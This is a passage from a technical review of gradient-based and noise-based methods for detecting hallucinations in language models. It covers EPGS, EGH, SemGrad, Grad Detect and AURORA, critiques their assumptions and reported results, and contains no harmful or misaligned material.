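The hypothesis treats confident errors as a kind of memorisation, and research on memorisation supports it in part. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) start from earlier findings that the loss is sharply curved around a single memorised example. They add that weights serving only a few examples look flat when curvature is averaged over the whole dataset. Suppose that each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction, and that all of them have a curvature of 5 in one shared direction. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is only 0.1 in each passage's own direction but still 5 in the shared direction.

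Merullo and colleagues used this to remove memorised material. They approximated the average curvature of selected weight matrices with the layer-block form of the Fisher matrix, split each matrix into components ordered by curvature, and deleted those with the least. They had trained one image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. The edit reduced the share of these images that the classifier gave their random label from 82% to 3.5%, and raised the share it gave their true label from 11% to 67%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. In this classifier, the errors depended on narrowly used weights, as hypothesised, and correct recognition did not.

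The same kind of edit separated memorisation from other abilities less cleanly in a language model, OLMo-2 7B. It cut verbatim recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edited model scored 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on answering questions from a supplied text, but only 74% to 86% on answering factual questions from memory. Accuracy fell by 78% on the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive, but changed by a few points at most on common ones, such as the largest city in a country.

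A true fact can also depend on narrowly used weights, especially if it is rare. Liew and colleagues concede that EPGS may flag such facts as hallucinations, and they consider that caution desirable where errors have serious consequences. But if the score responds to little support in the training data, it would separate common knowledge from rare knowledge, and would detect errors only to the extent that models err more on rare subjects. An AUROC over a mixed set of questions cannot show whether the score responds to rarity or to falsehood. A better test would compare true and false answers about equally rare subjects.

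### The reparameterisation objection

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to sharpness. Many networks use the function max(0, x), and multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α therefore changes the curvature of the loss but none of the network's outputs. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂ max(0, w₁x) and is trained to output 1 for the input 1 with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At any minimum with positive weights, λₘₐₓ is w₁² + w₂². It is 2 if both weights are 1 and about 100 if they are 10 and 0.1, although both networks compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that any network of this type at a minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large λₘₐₓ.

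Liew and colleagues reply that EPGS compares answers within one fixed model, so the scaling of the weights stays the same from one question to the next. This removes part of the problem, but the ranking of the answers can still depend on which of many equivalent scalings the model happens to have. Suppose answer A has gradient (3, 1) with respect to two weights in successive layers, and answer B has gradient (1, 2). A has the larger norm, 3.2 compared with 2.2. With α = 2, the first entry halves and the second doubles, which gives (1.5, 2) and (0.5, 4), so B has the larger norm, 4.0 compared with 2.5. The block that EPGS differentiates allows this kind of rescaling, because the feed-forward layers of Llama models contain two matrices, one of which can be multiplied by a factor and the other divided by it without changing the output. The scores may still be useful for the scaling that training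 produces, but the geometry does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested empirically.

The objection about the scale of the weights still applies to EPGS even though it perturbs the input, because its score consists of weight gradients. Dinh and colleagues also pointed out that sensitivity to the input depends on how the input is represented, since rescaling or otherwise transforming its coordinates changes the gradients. In EPGS, for example, the same noise standard deviation is 8.5 times the length of the embeddings in one model and 47 times in another.

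Adaptive sharpness partly solves this problem by scaling each weight's perturbation by the size of that weight. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the effects of layer rescaling then cancel out. For a gradient norm, the equivalent is to multiply each entry of the gradient by its weight before taking the norm, which Liew and colleagues did not try. This would not remove every ambiguity in a transformer, because attention allows more ways to change the weights without changing the output. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) points this out and redefines sharpness so that such changes do not affect it.

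Liew and colleagues also cite studies in which sharpness predicted how well networks generalise. The evidence is much weaker for transformers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Across all their experiments, sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the learning rate. But these results concern whole models. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured every model on the same examples because different examples have different loss surfaces. EPGS compares different examples in a single model, so none of these studies settles whether it should work.

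### Noise without gradients

A simpler test of stability is to disturb the model and see whether its answer changes. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, do this without a backward pass. For each answer, they draw a new random vector with entries between 0 and a small maximum, and add it to the activations of the feed-forward layers in roughly the top third of the model. They use the same vector for all these layers and all tokens of the answer, since independent noise in different layers might cancel out. They sample ten answers this way at a temperature of 0.5, compute the entropy of the final answers, and flag the majority answer if the entropy is high.

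Adding a constant vector to a layer's activations has nearly the same effect as changing the layer's bias weights. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret each noisy run as a draw from a set of plausible models, and the method as a rough substitute for the Bayesian posterior. Ordinary sampling reflects mainly aleatoric uncertainty, and the noise is meant to add epistemic uncertainty. When they used sampling and noise separately on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the two entropies had a correlation of 0.58, so each contained some information the other lacked.

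The table gives the AUROC without and with noise for three of the six models. CSQA tests common-sense knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |

Across all six models, the gain was 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K and at most 0.02 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger on GSM8K because noise can accumulate over more steps in a chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer. The noise did not make the answers worse. In Llama-2-7B, the majority answer on GSM8K was correct 23.6% of the time without noise and 24.1% with it.

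The noise level was chosen on validation data, and the noise can only raise activations, so it is a crude model of the true posterior. Unlike the delta method, however, it can perturb a confident model enough to change its answer.

Stubborn hallucinations are the hardest case for this approach because Liew and colleagues define them as errors whose output probabilities barely change under a small perturbation. By definition, only a larger perturbation could reveal them. The modest gains on TriviaQA are consistent with this difficulty, but Liu and colleagues did not separate high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones. Neither group compared its method with the other's.

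## Gradients with respect to hidden states and embeddings

Adding noise to a model's internal values shows how its answer responds to a few random disturbances. A gradient with respect to those values gives the response to any small disturbance. Let h be a hidden state that the model computes from a question, y its answer, and g the gradient of log p(y) with respect to h. A small shift Δ in the hidden state then gives

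log p(y; h + Δ) ≈ log p(y; h) + gᵀΔ.

For example, if g = (0.5, −2) and Δ = (0.1, 0.1), the log-probability falls by 0.15, so the answer becomes about 14% less likely. When g has a large norm, a small change in how the model represents the question can greatly change the answer's probability.

For a linear layer with weights W and input a, the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀδ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Unlike the weight gradient δaᵀ, it does not have a as a factor, so it avoids the direct dependence on activation size that made GradNorm unreliable.

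### Many correct wordings

Unlike a photograph of a cat, which has one correct label, a fact can be worded correctly in many ways. A model asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds could reply "Nothing", "Nothing happens" or "They pass through your digestive system". The probability is split among these answers, so each can have a low probability even if all of them state the same fact and no other answer is likely. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, which a method that uses only one answer cannot do.

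*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026) explains why this is a problem for weight gradients. Training minimises the average loss over the answers people give, so the average gradient is zero at the optimum. If there is only one right answer, its gradient must therefore be zero, but if there are several, their individual gradients can be nonzero as long as they average to zero.

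Suppose two wordings are equally good and a perfectly trained model gives each a probability of 0.5. In the output layer, the error p − t is (−0.5, 0.5) when the first wording is the target and (0.5, −0.5) when the second is. These errors average to zero, but a detector that uses the model's own answer as its target computes only one of them. It would compute the same error if one of the two answers were false.

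The gradient with respect to h can distinguish these cases. It equals Jᵀ(t − p), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. For the two wordings, this is half the gradient of the difference between their logits. If small changes in h move both logits equally, the gradient is zero even though the error t − p is not.

### EGH and the missing question

An earlier method compared a model's output with and without the question. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding and Gradient Say Wrong*, assumed that a hallucinated answer depends too little on the text it is supposed to respond to. Their detector, EGH, runs a language model on the answer twice, once after the question Q and once with masked zeros in its place. It then adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two predictions for each answer token:

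D = Σᵢ KL[P(Aᵢ | Q) ‖ P(Aᵢ | 0)].

A small D means the model would have found the answer about as likely without the question. On the HaluEval benchmark, the average divergence was lower for hallucinated answers (6.7 × 10⁻⁵) than for others (9.6 × 10⁻⁵). But a logistic regression on this divergence and the cross-entropy was only 67.7% accurate on the question-answering part.

To obtain more than a single number, Hu and colleagues wrote D as a first-order Taylor expansion around the input without the question:

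D([Q, A]) ≈ D([0, A]) + ∇D([0, A])ᵀ([Q, A] − [0, A]).

EGH uses the two factors of the last term as separate features. The embedding feature E is the difference between the answer's last-layer hidden vectors in the two runs. The gradient feature G comes from backpropagating D to the same layer. EGH computes 0.8E + 0.2G and averages the result over the answer's tokens. It then passes the average to a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

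The expansion does not really justify these features. At [0, A] the two distributions are identical, so D is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The first informative term is the second-order one, which Hu and colleagues drop because it takes too much computation. In practice, their algorithm backpropagates the divergence between the runs with and without the question, which gives a nonzero gradient. The gradient with respect to the last hidden vector of the run without the question is Wᵀ(p₀ − p_Q), where W is the output matrix and p₀ and p_Q are the token probabilities without and with the question. So this feature, like GradNorm, can be computed with forward passes alone.

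The table gives percent accuracy on HaluEval. EGH used Llama-2-7B and trained a separate classifier for each task on 10% of the data. SAPLMA is a probe that reads hidden states from the same model. The last row comes from asking ChatGPT whether each answer contained a hallucination.

| Method | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGH | 97.2 | 77.1 | 95.1 | 83.0 |
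| SAPLMA | 95.3 | 73.6 | 93.7 | 79.2 |
| ChatGPT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 86.0 |

EGH is weakest on the general questions. Only 815 of the 5,000 answers contain hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged an answer would be right about 83.7% of the time, slightly more often than EGH. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result to this imbalance, and also suggest that the errors here are mostly false statements about the world, which EGH cannot check. EGH does better when an answer ignores or contradicts the question.

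On SelfCheckGPT, a set of 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, EGH had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.898 after training on a tenth of the data. Trained only on HaluEval, it reached 0.872, about the same as the best earlier method (0.873). On HADES, which labels individual words, it raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.0% with BERT as the underlying model, and by less with GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

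The gradient contributed little to these results. In the dialogue task, accuracy was 74.2% with the gradient feature alone, 76.5% with the embedding feature alone and 77.4% with the best mixture. ChatGPT had written the HaluEval answers and Llama-2 only read them, so high accuracy there shows that one model's internal values can help to spot another model's false answers, not that a model's gradients reveal its own errors.

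### From paraphrases to a gradient

SemGrad, introduced in the 2026 paper on semantics-preserving embeddings, treats strong sensitivity to the question as a warning sign, whereas EGH treats weak dependence on it as one. Both can be right because EGH removes the whole question, while SemGrad considers only a tiny shift in it. For example, the answer "Paris" should depend on which country the question names, but not on whether the question begins with "What is" or "Tell me".

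The paper's claim that SemGrad is the first gradient-based method for estimating uncertainty in free-form generation is too broad. EGH had used a gradient to detect hallucinations in generated text two years earlier, though with a trained classifier instead of an uncertainty score. Grünefeld and colleagues published their gradient norm, an uncertainty score for free-text answers, in March 2026, two months before SemGrad. The SemGrad paper cites neither. Its new contribution compared with both is an untrained score based on the derivative with respect to the model's representation of the question.

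The premise comes from *ESI*, in which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the meaning of a question determines the answer, so a model that has learned this relation should give the same output when only the wording changes. They paraphrased the prompt or deleted single letters from some of its words, then measured how far the token probabilities of the original answer moved. In practice, rewording a prompt often does change a model's output. Cox, Xu and colleagues, in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that equivalent prompts can produce very different distributions of answers, so the uncertainty measured for one prompt may not reflect uncertainty about its meaning.

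SemGrad replaces the rewritten prompts with a derivative. For this it needs a hidden state that encodes the meaning of the question and not just its wording, and it finds one with the Semantic Preservation Score (SPS). For a given layer and token position,

SPS = (average cosine similarity between paraphrases of one question) − (average cosine similarity between different questions).

If paraphrases have a similarity of 0.95 and different questions have a similarity of 0.60, the SPS is 0.35. At a position where these similarities are 0.99 and 0.98, the SPS is 0.01, because the hidden state there hardly depends on the question.

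The researchers used a DeepSeek model to write five paraphrases of each question and computed the SPS for every layer at the last ten token positions. Each model's best position was the same for all three datasets. It was a chat-template marker that opens a new message in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and the last token of the user's input in Mistral-Nemo. At these positions, the SPS was close to zero in the lower layers and high across a broad band in the upper half.

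SemGrad therefore uses the hidden states of all layers in the upper half except the last, which would be layers 17 to 31 in a 32-layer model. It leaves out the last layer because later tokens cannot attend to its hidden state.

### The SemGrad score

The model first produces an answer by always choosing its most probable token. SemGrad takes the log-probability of each answer token, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. One backward pass then gives the gradient of this sum with respect to the selected hidden states h, and the score is the average absolute value of its entries:

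S = (1/d) ‖∇ₕ Σₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ)‖₁,

where d is the number of entries in h. The weight ωₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token t, which SemGrad treats as a constant during differentiation. Words that contribute little to the meaning are usually easy to predict, so they have low entropy and count for little.

The argument from paraphrases supports this score only loosely, for two reasons. First, paraphrasing moves a hidden state only in certain directions, but the gradient norm measures sensitivity in all directions, including those that lead toward a different question. The SPS does not restrict the directions, because it selects only layers and positions. Projecting the gradient onto the hidden-state differences between paraphrases would match the premise more closely, much as GradOrth projects gradients onto the main directions of its training features. Second, a paraphrase changes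 the hidden states at many positions, whereas SemGrad considers a shift at only one and holds the preceding words fixed.

The paper also describes SemGrad as independent of how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on one answer, but the formula contradicts this. For a one-token answer with two candidates, the score is (1 − p) times the entropy times the average absolute gradient of the logit difference, where p is the probability of the answer given. The product of the first two factors falls from 0.27 at p = 0.6 to 0.00056 at p = 0.99, because 1 − p shrinks by a factor of 40 and the entropy by a factor of 12. A wrong answer given with probability 0.99 would therefore need a logit difference about 480 times as sensitive to the question to get the same score as an answer given with probability 0.6.

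### Results on question answering

The researchers tested SemGrad on Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo 12B, using questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Questions in TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, have one right answer, while those in TruthfulQA often have several. The researchers used an automatic measure of semantic similarity to decide whether each answer was correct. When they used a language model to judge Llama's answers, the ranking of methods was much the same.

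Besides SemGrad, the paper introduces ParaGrad, which uses the same formula but differentiates with respect to the weights of the output matrix. HybridGrad combines the two:

HybridGrad = (1 − e^(−ω̄)) SemGrad + e^(−ω̄) ParaGrad,

where ω̄ is the average token entropy. It relies more on ParaGrad when entropy is low. The 11 competing methods include a version of ExGrad, simplified to the gradient for the model's own answer without entropy weights. SAR samples several answers and gives more weight to relevant words and answers. G-NLL is minus the log-probability of the answer and needs neither sampling nor a gradient.

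The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Method | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridGrad | 0.754 | 0.839 | 0.705 | 0.766 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| SAR | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| ExGrad, simplified | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.641 | 0.739 |
| G-NLL | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.631 | 0.695 |
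| P(True) | 0.645 | 0.788 | 0.524 | 0.652 |

SemGrad has an advantage only on TruthfulQA, as expected from the argument about multiple wordings. It leads SAR and ParaGrad there by 0.033 and ExGrad by 0.062. ParaGrad, which adds the entropy weights but still differentiates with respect to the output matrix, is 0.029 ahead of ExGrad, so the weights account for nearly half of SemGrad's lead over ExGrad. On the two datasets with single answers, the plain probability of the answer, which needs no backward pass, does slightly better than SemGrad. These gaps are small, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions.

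The comparison between SemGrad and ParaGrad sets hidden states against only the output matrix, because ParaGrad covers no other weights. Gradients with respect to deeper weights, such as those in EPGS, might behave differently.

In the ablations, switching between the L1 and L2 norms made almost no difference, while removing the entropy weights consistently hurt performance. The position with the highest SPS worked better than the last input token, and in Llama and Qwen, hidden states with a higher SPS tended to give higher AUROCs. These results support the choice of where to differentiate, but are indirect evidence for the premise. A direct test would compare each question's SemGrad score with how much the output changes under real paraphrases. The researchers expect SemGrad to weaken on long answers, where many correct or uninformative tokens could dilute the signal.

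### Answers that are stable and wrong

If a model that knows an answer is stable under rewording, then instability suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. But a stable model may still be wrong, because it can learn a falsehood thoroughly enough to repeat it however the question is worded.

The SemGrad paper does not report how well SemGrad detects confident errors alone. The closest evidence it gives is a comparison of two datasets. Llama 3.1 gave more wrong answers with low entropy on SciQ than on TriviaQA. Averaged over the models, ParaGrad beat SemGrad by 0.023 on TriviaQA but by only 0.005 on SciQ. Confident errors therefore seem to remove much of ParaGrad's advantage, but ParaGrad still leads on SciQ, where SemGrad's AUROC is 0.08 lower than on TriviaQA.

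Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, but did not test gradients on them. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most probable answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC of a probe on hidden states fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79.

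A model that repeats an error for one prompt might still answer correctly for another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions while varying the phrasing, instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation. They always gave a confident wrong answer to another 36%, and for the remaining 2% they expressed uncertainty at least once but were never right. When one of the instructions invited the models to say they didn't know, the share of questions that always got a confident wrong answer fell from 36% to 4%.

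SemGrad could miss more or fewer errors than the 36%. It could detect some errors in that group, because a model may give a different wrong answer to each paraphrase. It could also miss some of the correctable errors, because the model's answer may be stable close to the original wording. The median question in the correctable group was answered correctly on only 17% of its paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Scoring SemGrad separately on the two groups would show how much this matters.

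A stability measure can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging a correct answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly in their original form but incorrectly when paraphrased. Even a perfect stability measure would flag the model's answers to the original questions.

Self-consistent errors may be easier to find with a second model, because models often disagree about them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model's hidden states, the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise found that when a model's samples agree, other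 models disagree with its answer more often if the answer is wrong.

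## Classifiers trained on parameter-gradient patterns

Gradient norms, EPGS and SemGrad each rely on an assumption about what the gradient of a wrong answer looks like. Such an assumption can fail in a particular model, since Grünefeld and colleagues found that the relationship between gradient size and error could reverse from one language model to another. A trained classifier avoids this problem because it learns the relationship from answers already marked right or wrong. Two detectors from June 2026, Grad Detect and AURORA, work this way. Both summarise the gradients of many weight matrices and feed the summaries to a second neural network.

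### Why direction needs examples

Grad Detect compares gradients by cosine similarity because their size varies with the length of the text. Suppose a layer has two weights, and its average gradient is (3, 1) for questions the model answered correctly and (1, 3) for questions it got wrong. A new question with gradient (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first average and 0.71 with the second. Both figures stay the same if the new gradient doubles to (4, 2).

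The direction of a gradient in a space of billions of weights has no built-in meaning, unlike a size of zero, which means that the model needs no adjustment to fit the target. A detector can use the direction only by comparing it with the gradients of questions whose outcomes are known.

A plain average may be a good enough summary of those known cases. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built detectors for concepts such as gender, emotion and the language of a text, using 15 tasks and ten language models. Averaging the differences between contrasting examples worked better for detection than training a small encoder-decoder on them. However, the detectors identified concepts in the text rather than errors by the model.

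### How Grad Detect works

Kamat and colleagues first have the model answer each question by choosing the most probable token at each step. A second language model compares the reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or "did not answer", which covers refusals and replies that give no definite answer. The researchers checked 500 of these labels by hand and agreed with nearly all of them. They then discard examples until the outcomes are equally common, so guessing between two outcomes would be right half the time.

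The researchers compute the loss on an appended "Sure" or "Unfortunately" instead of on the reply, and keep only the gradient entries for the down-projection matrices. In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a down-projection matrix to return the result to the original length. The researchers based the choice of these matrices on earlier research in which feed-forward blocks promoted particular concepts in the model's predictions.

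Kamat and colleagues use half of the examples to compute reference gradients. For each layer, they average the gradients separately by outcome and by appended word, which gives six references. They use the other half to train the classifier. For each question in this half, they compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and the references at each layer, which reduces a huge gradient to a few numbers per layer. A small transformer treats the layers as a sequence of tokens and predicts the outcome, which lets it learn from combinations of layers.

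Grad Detect preserves some effect of gradient size. It averages the raw gradients and normalises only the average, so questions with large gradients influence the references most.

Kamat and colleagues tested 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. The table gives the range across models. PopQA consists of questions about little-known people and things.

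| Dataset | Correct or incorrect, accuracy | Correct or incorrect, AUROC | Answered or not, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.2–77.8% | 0.81–0.86 | 96.2–99.5% |
| SciQ | 71.3–75.9% | 0.78–0.84 | 95.8–99.3% |
| PopQA | 73.0–77.5% | 0.80–0.86 | 95.2–99.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.9–77.4% | 0.80–0.86 | 94.4–98.7% |

Larger models gave better results within every family. On TriviaQA, Grad Detect's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and it also beat a probe on hidden states. Kamat and colleagues report a lead over semantic entropy of 10 to 12 points of accuracy, but their full results show a lead of only 3 to 6 points.

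It is hard to tell how well these figures would hold up on new questions, because Kamat and colleagues describe a reference half and a training half but no separate test set, and they report only the best reference category. The differences between datasets are also oddly regular. Compared with TriviaQA, accuracy for each of the 11 models was 0.2 or 0.3 points lower on PopQA, 0.3 or 0.4 points lower on TruthfulQA, and 1.8 to 2.1 points lower on SciQ. On a dataset as small as TruthfulQA, chance alone should move a model's accuracy by a point or two. Kamat and colleagues take the similar results across datasets as evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the dataset, but they don't explain why the differences are nearly constant across models. An independent replication would be especially valuable.

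### Predicting from the question alone

Grad Detect puts a fixed word in place of the reply, so the gradient does not depend on the answer the model gives. If a model sampled ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia, six of them "Canberra" and four "Sydney", Grad Detect would give all ten the same score. Like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), it estimates whether the model will answer a question correctly, not whether a particular answer is wrong. This difference does not show up in the experiments because the model always picks its most probable token and so gives only one answer per question.

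Such a prediction is useful before the model writes anything, for example to decide whether the model should search for the answer first. It can't help choose between two answers or detect that a long answer went wrong halfway through.

The gradient contains a little information about the answer the model is about to give. The backward pass starts from the error p − t, where p includes a probability for every possible first token of the reply. These probabilities show how strongly the model favours a name if the reply would begin with one, but they show very little if it would begin with "The".

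A detector that works from the question can also succeed by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* (2025) proposes a way to measure this effect and concludes that existing detectors rely on it heavily. Such shortcuts improve benchmark scores but do not carry over to questions from other domains. Kamat and colleagues do not report testing their classifier on a dataset it was not trained on, or comparing it with a classifier that uses only the question's text. Either experiment would help show how much Grad Detect relies on shortcuts.

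An ablation by Kamat and colleagues makes the concern more serious. They tried all 12 combinations of reference outcome and appended word, and accuracy varied by less than two points. Even for telling correct from incorrect answers, the average gradient of unanswered questions was about as useful a reference as the average gradient of correctly answered ones. Perhaps the references mostly serve as fixed directions for describing a question, and the classifier learns the rest. The choice of references still matters, since accuracy fell by six points when the researchers built them only from examples about which the model was uncertain.

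The first word of a response may explain Grad Detect's 94% to 99% accuracy on abstention. Refusals often begin with "Unfortunately", and the forward pass already gives the probability of that word. Kamat and colleagues compare Grad Detect with other methods only on correctness, so their results do not show that detecting abstention requires gradients.

### Which layers matter

Kamat and colleagues state in their abstract that the final five layers hold over 97% of the useful gradient signal. They base this on an ablation in which a classifier using only those layers kept 98% to 99% of the full accuracy on TriviaQA. But a classifier using only the first five layers kept 96% to 97%, so the ablation does not show that the signal is concentrated in the final layers.

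Accuracy also overstates how much signal remains. With all its layers, Qwen2.5 7B reached 76.8%, so random guessing would keep 65% of the full accuracy. Of the accuracy above 50%, the last five layers kept 95% to 99% across the 11 models, and the first five kept 91% or 92%. The signal is therefore spread through the network with much duplication, and the later layers have only a modest advantage. The detailed analysis by Kamat and colleagues supports this reading better than their abstract does.

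The result for the first layers is surprising because early layers were of little use in the image detectors GradNorm and GAIA. The signal could come from the early layer's activations, which reflect the wording of the question, or from the backpropagated error that multiplies them, so the result does not prove that a model computes anything about its own reliability so early. Training a separate classifier on each factor could show where the signal comes from.

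### How AURORA builds its features

*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) judges a particular answer on the premise that a true one should fit the model's existing weights, whereas learning a false one would change them in a lopsided way. In a preliminary experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on hallucinated answers turned its weight matrices further from their original directions than fine-tuning it on correct answers did, particularly in the deeper layers. AURORA checks for the same pattern in a single training step that it computes but doesn't apply.

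The model reads a question and an answer, and the loss is minus the log-probability of the answer. AURORA then computes gradients for LoRA adapters. These represent a change to a weight matrix W₀ as the product of two thin matrices,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng use r = 16 and α = 32. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapters have no effect at first. The paper approximates the change from one step, apart from its sign and size, as

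δW = (∂L/∂B)A + B(∂L/∂A).

Let D be the ordinary gradient ∂L/∂W. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂B = (α/r)DAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = (α/r)BᵀD. Since B is zero, the gradient for A is zero and the second term disappears, which leaves

δW = (α/r)DAᵀA.

The researchers also drop a second-order term as negligible. At this starting point it is exactly zero.

AURORA therefore uses the ordinary gradient after AᵀA has reduced it to 16 random directions on the input side. A layer's input has thousands of coordinates, so this reduction loses much of the detail about which inputs matter. The features also depend on the random draw of A, which must stay the same for every example. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng do not report how much the results vary between draws.

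The weights after the hypothetical step are G = W − γδW, where γ sets the length of the step. Three features compare G with W.

Two of them are skewness values. AURORA computes the cosine similarity between each row of W and the same row of G, which shows how far the step turns that row. It then standardises the cosines, cubes them and takes the average, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. It repeats this for the columns. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng interpret a strongly *positive* value as a sign that a few rows turn much more than the rest, but that pattern should give a negative value. For example, if four rows have a cosine of 1 and a fifth has a cosine of 0.9, the skewness is −1.5. The classifier can learn either sign, so this mistake in interpretation doesn't affect its accuracy.

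The rotation ratio comes from a singular value decomposition. This breaks W into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. AURORA keeps the 128 strongest, with output directions U and input directions V, and computes

S̃ = UᵀGV.

Without the step, S̃ would be a diagonal matrix of the components' strengths. Off-diagonal entries appear when the step mixes the components. The ratio is the norm of the off-diagonal part divided by the norm of S̃, multiplied by 500 for convenience. If two components have strengths 10 and 5 and the step adds off-diagonal entries of 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio before scaling is 0.5/11.2, or 0.045. A change that lies entirely outside the 128 directions does not affect the ratio.

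Gradient size affects the rotation ratio much more than the skewness. For a small step, doubling the gradient makes every cosine fall about four times as far below 1, so the distribution keeps its shape and the skewness hardly changes. In the example above, the same doubling raises the rotation ratio from 0.045 to 0.089. In practice the unscaled ratio is usually below 0.002, so the steps are small enough for this analysis to apply. The rotation ratio is therefore roughly the norm of a selected part of the gradient, and it has the familiar weakness of being affected by confidence and text length.

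AURORA standardises the three features for each weight matrix and passes them to a classifier. The classifier has 16 layers of width 4,096 and about 250 million weights, although Zhang, Zhang and Zheng call it lightweight. It learns from 8,000 examples per dataset.

### Results for AURORA

The researchers used HaluEval, TriviaQA, SQuAD and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true answers and the accuracy on false answers. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, balanced accuracy averaged between 94.0% and 96.9%, depending on the model. The table shows the results of testing Llama-3-8B's classifier on other datasets.

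| Trained on | HaluEval | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 96.2% | 76.1% | 83.4% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA | 56.3% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 63.8% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| SQuAD | 72.9% | 74.2% | 79.2% | 84.1% |

For the first row, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng report a "generalization accuracy" of 80%, which includes the result on HaluEval itself. The average over the other three datasets is 75%.

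They tested the features separately on Gemma 3 12B with a classifier trained on HaluEval.

| Features | HaluEval | Average over the four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.1% | 89.1% |
| All but the rotation ratio | 98.1% | 88.0% |
| Column skewness only | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Rotation ratio only | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Row skewness only | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| All three, not standardised | 94.9% | 82.5% |

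These scores are the highest reached on the test sets during training, so all are somewhat optimistic. Any single feature was nearly sufficient on HaluEval, but combining features helped on the other datasets.

Later layers had a clearer advantage than in Grad Detect. With Llama-3-8B, features from the feed-forward matrices of the early layers gave 89.0% on HaluEval and 67.3% on average, compared with 95.6% and 76.5% for the last layers. The value projection, which determines what information attention copies between tokens, was the most useful single type of matrix. Features from the last layers' value projections alone gave 96.2% on HaluEval and 78.0% on average.

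Model size made little difference. Accuracy on HaluEval was 95.7% with a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters and 96.9% with a Llama model of 70 billion. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy was 76.8% with the smaller model and 83.0% with the larger, but 84.6% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. If AURORA worked by detecting conflicts between an answer and the model's knowledge, it should do much better with a large model, which knows far more facts. The similar accuracies on HaluEval suggest that the classifier can recognise many of the false answers there without knowing the true ones.

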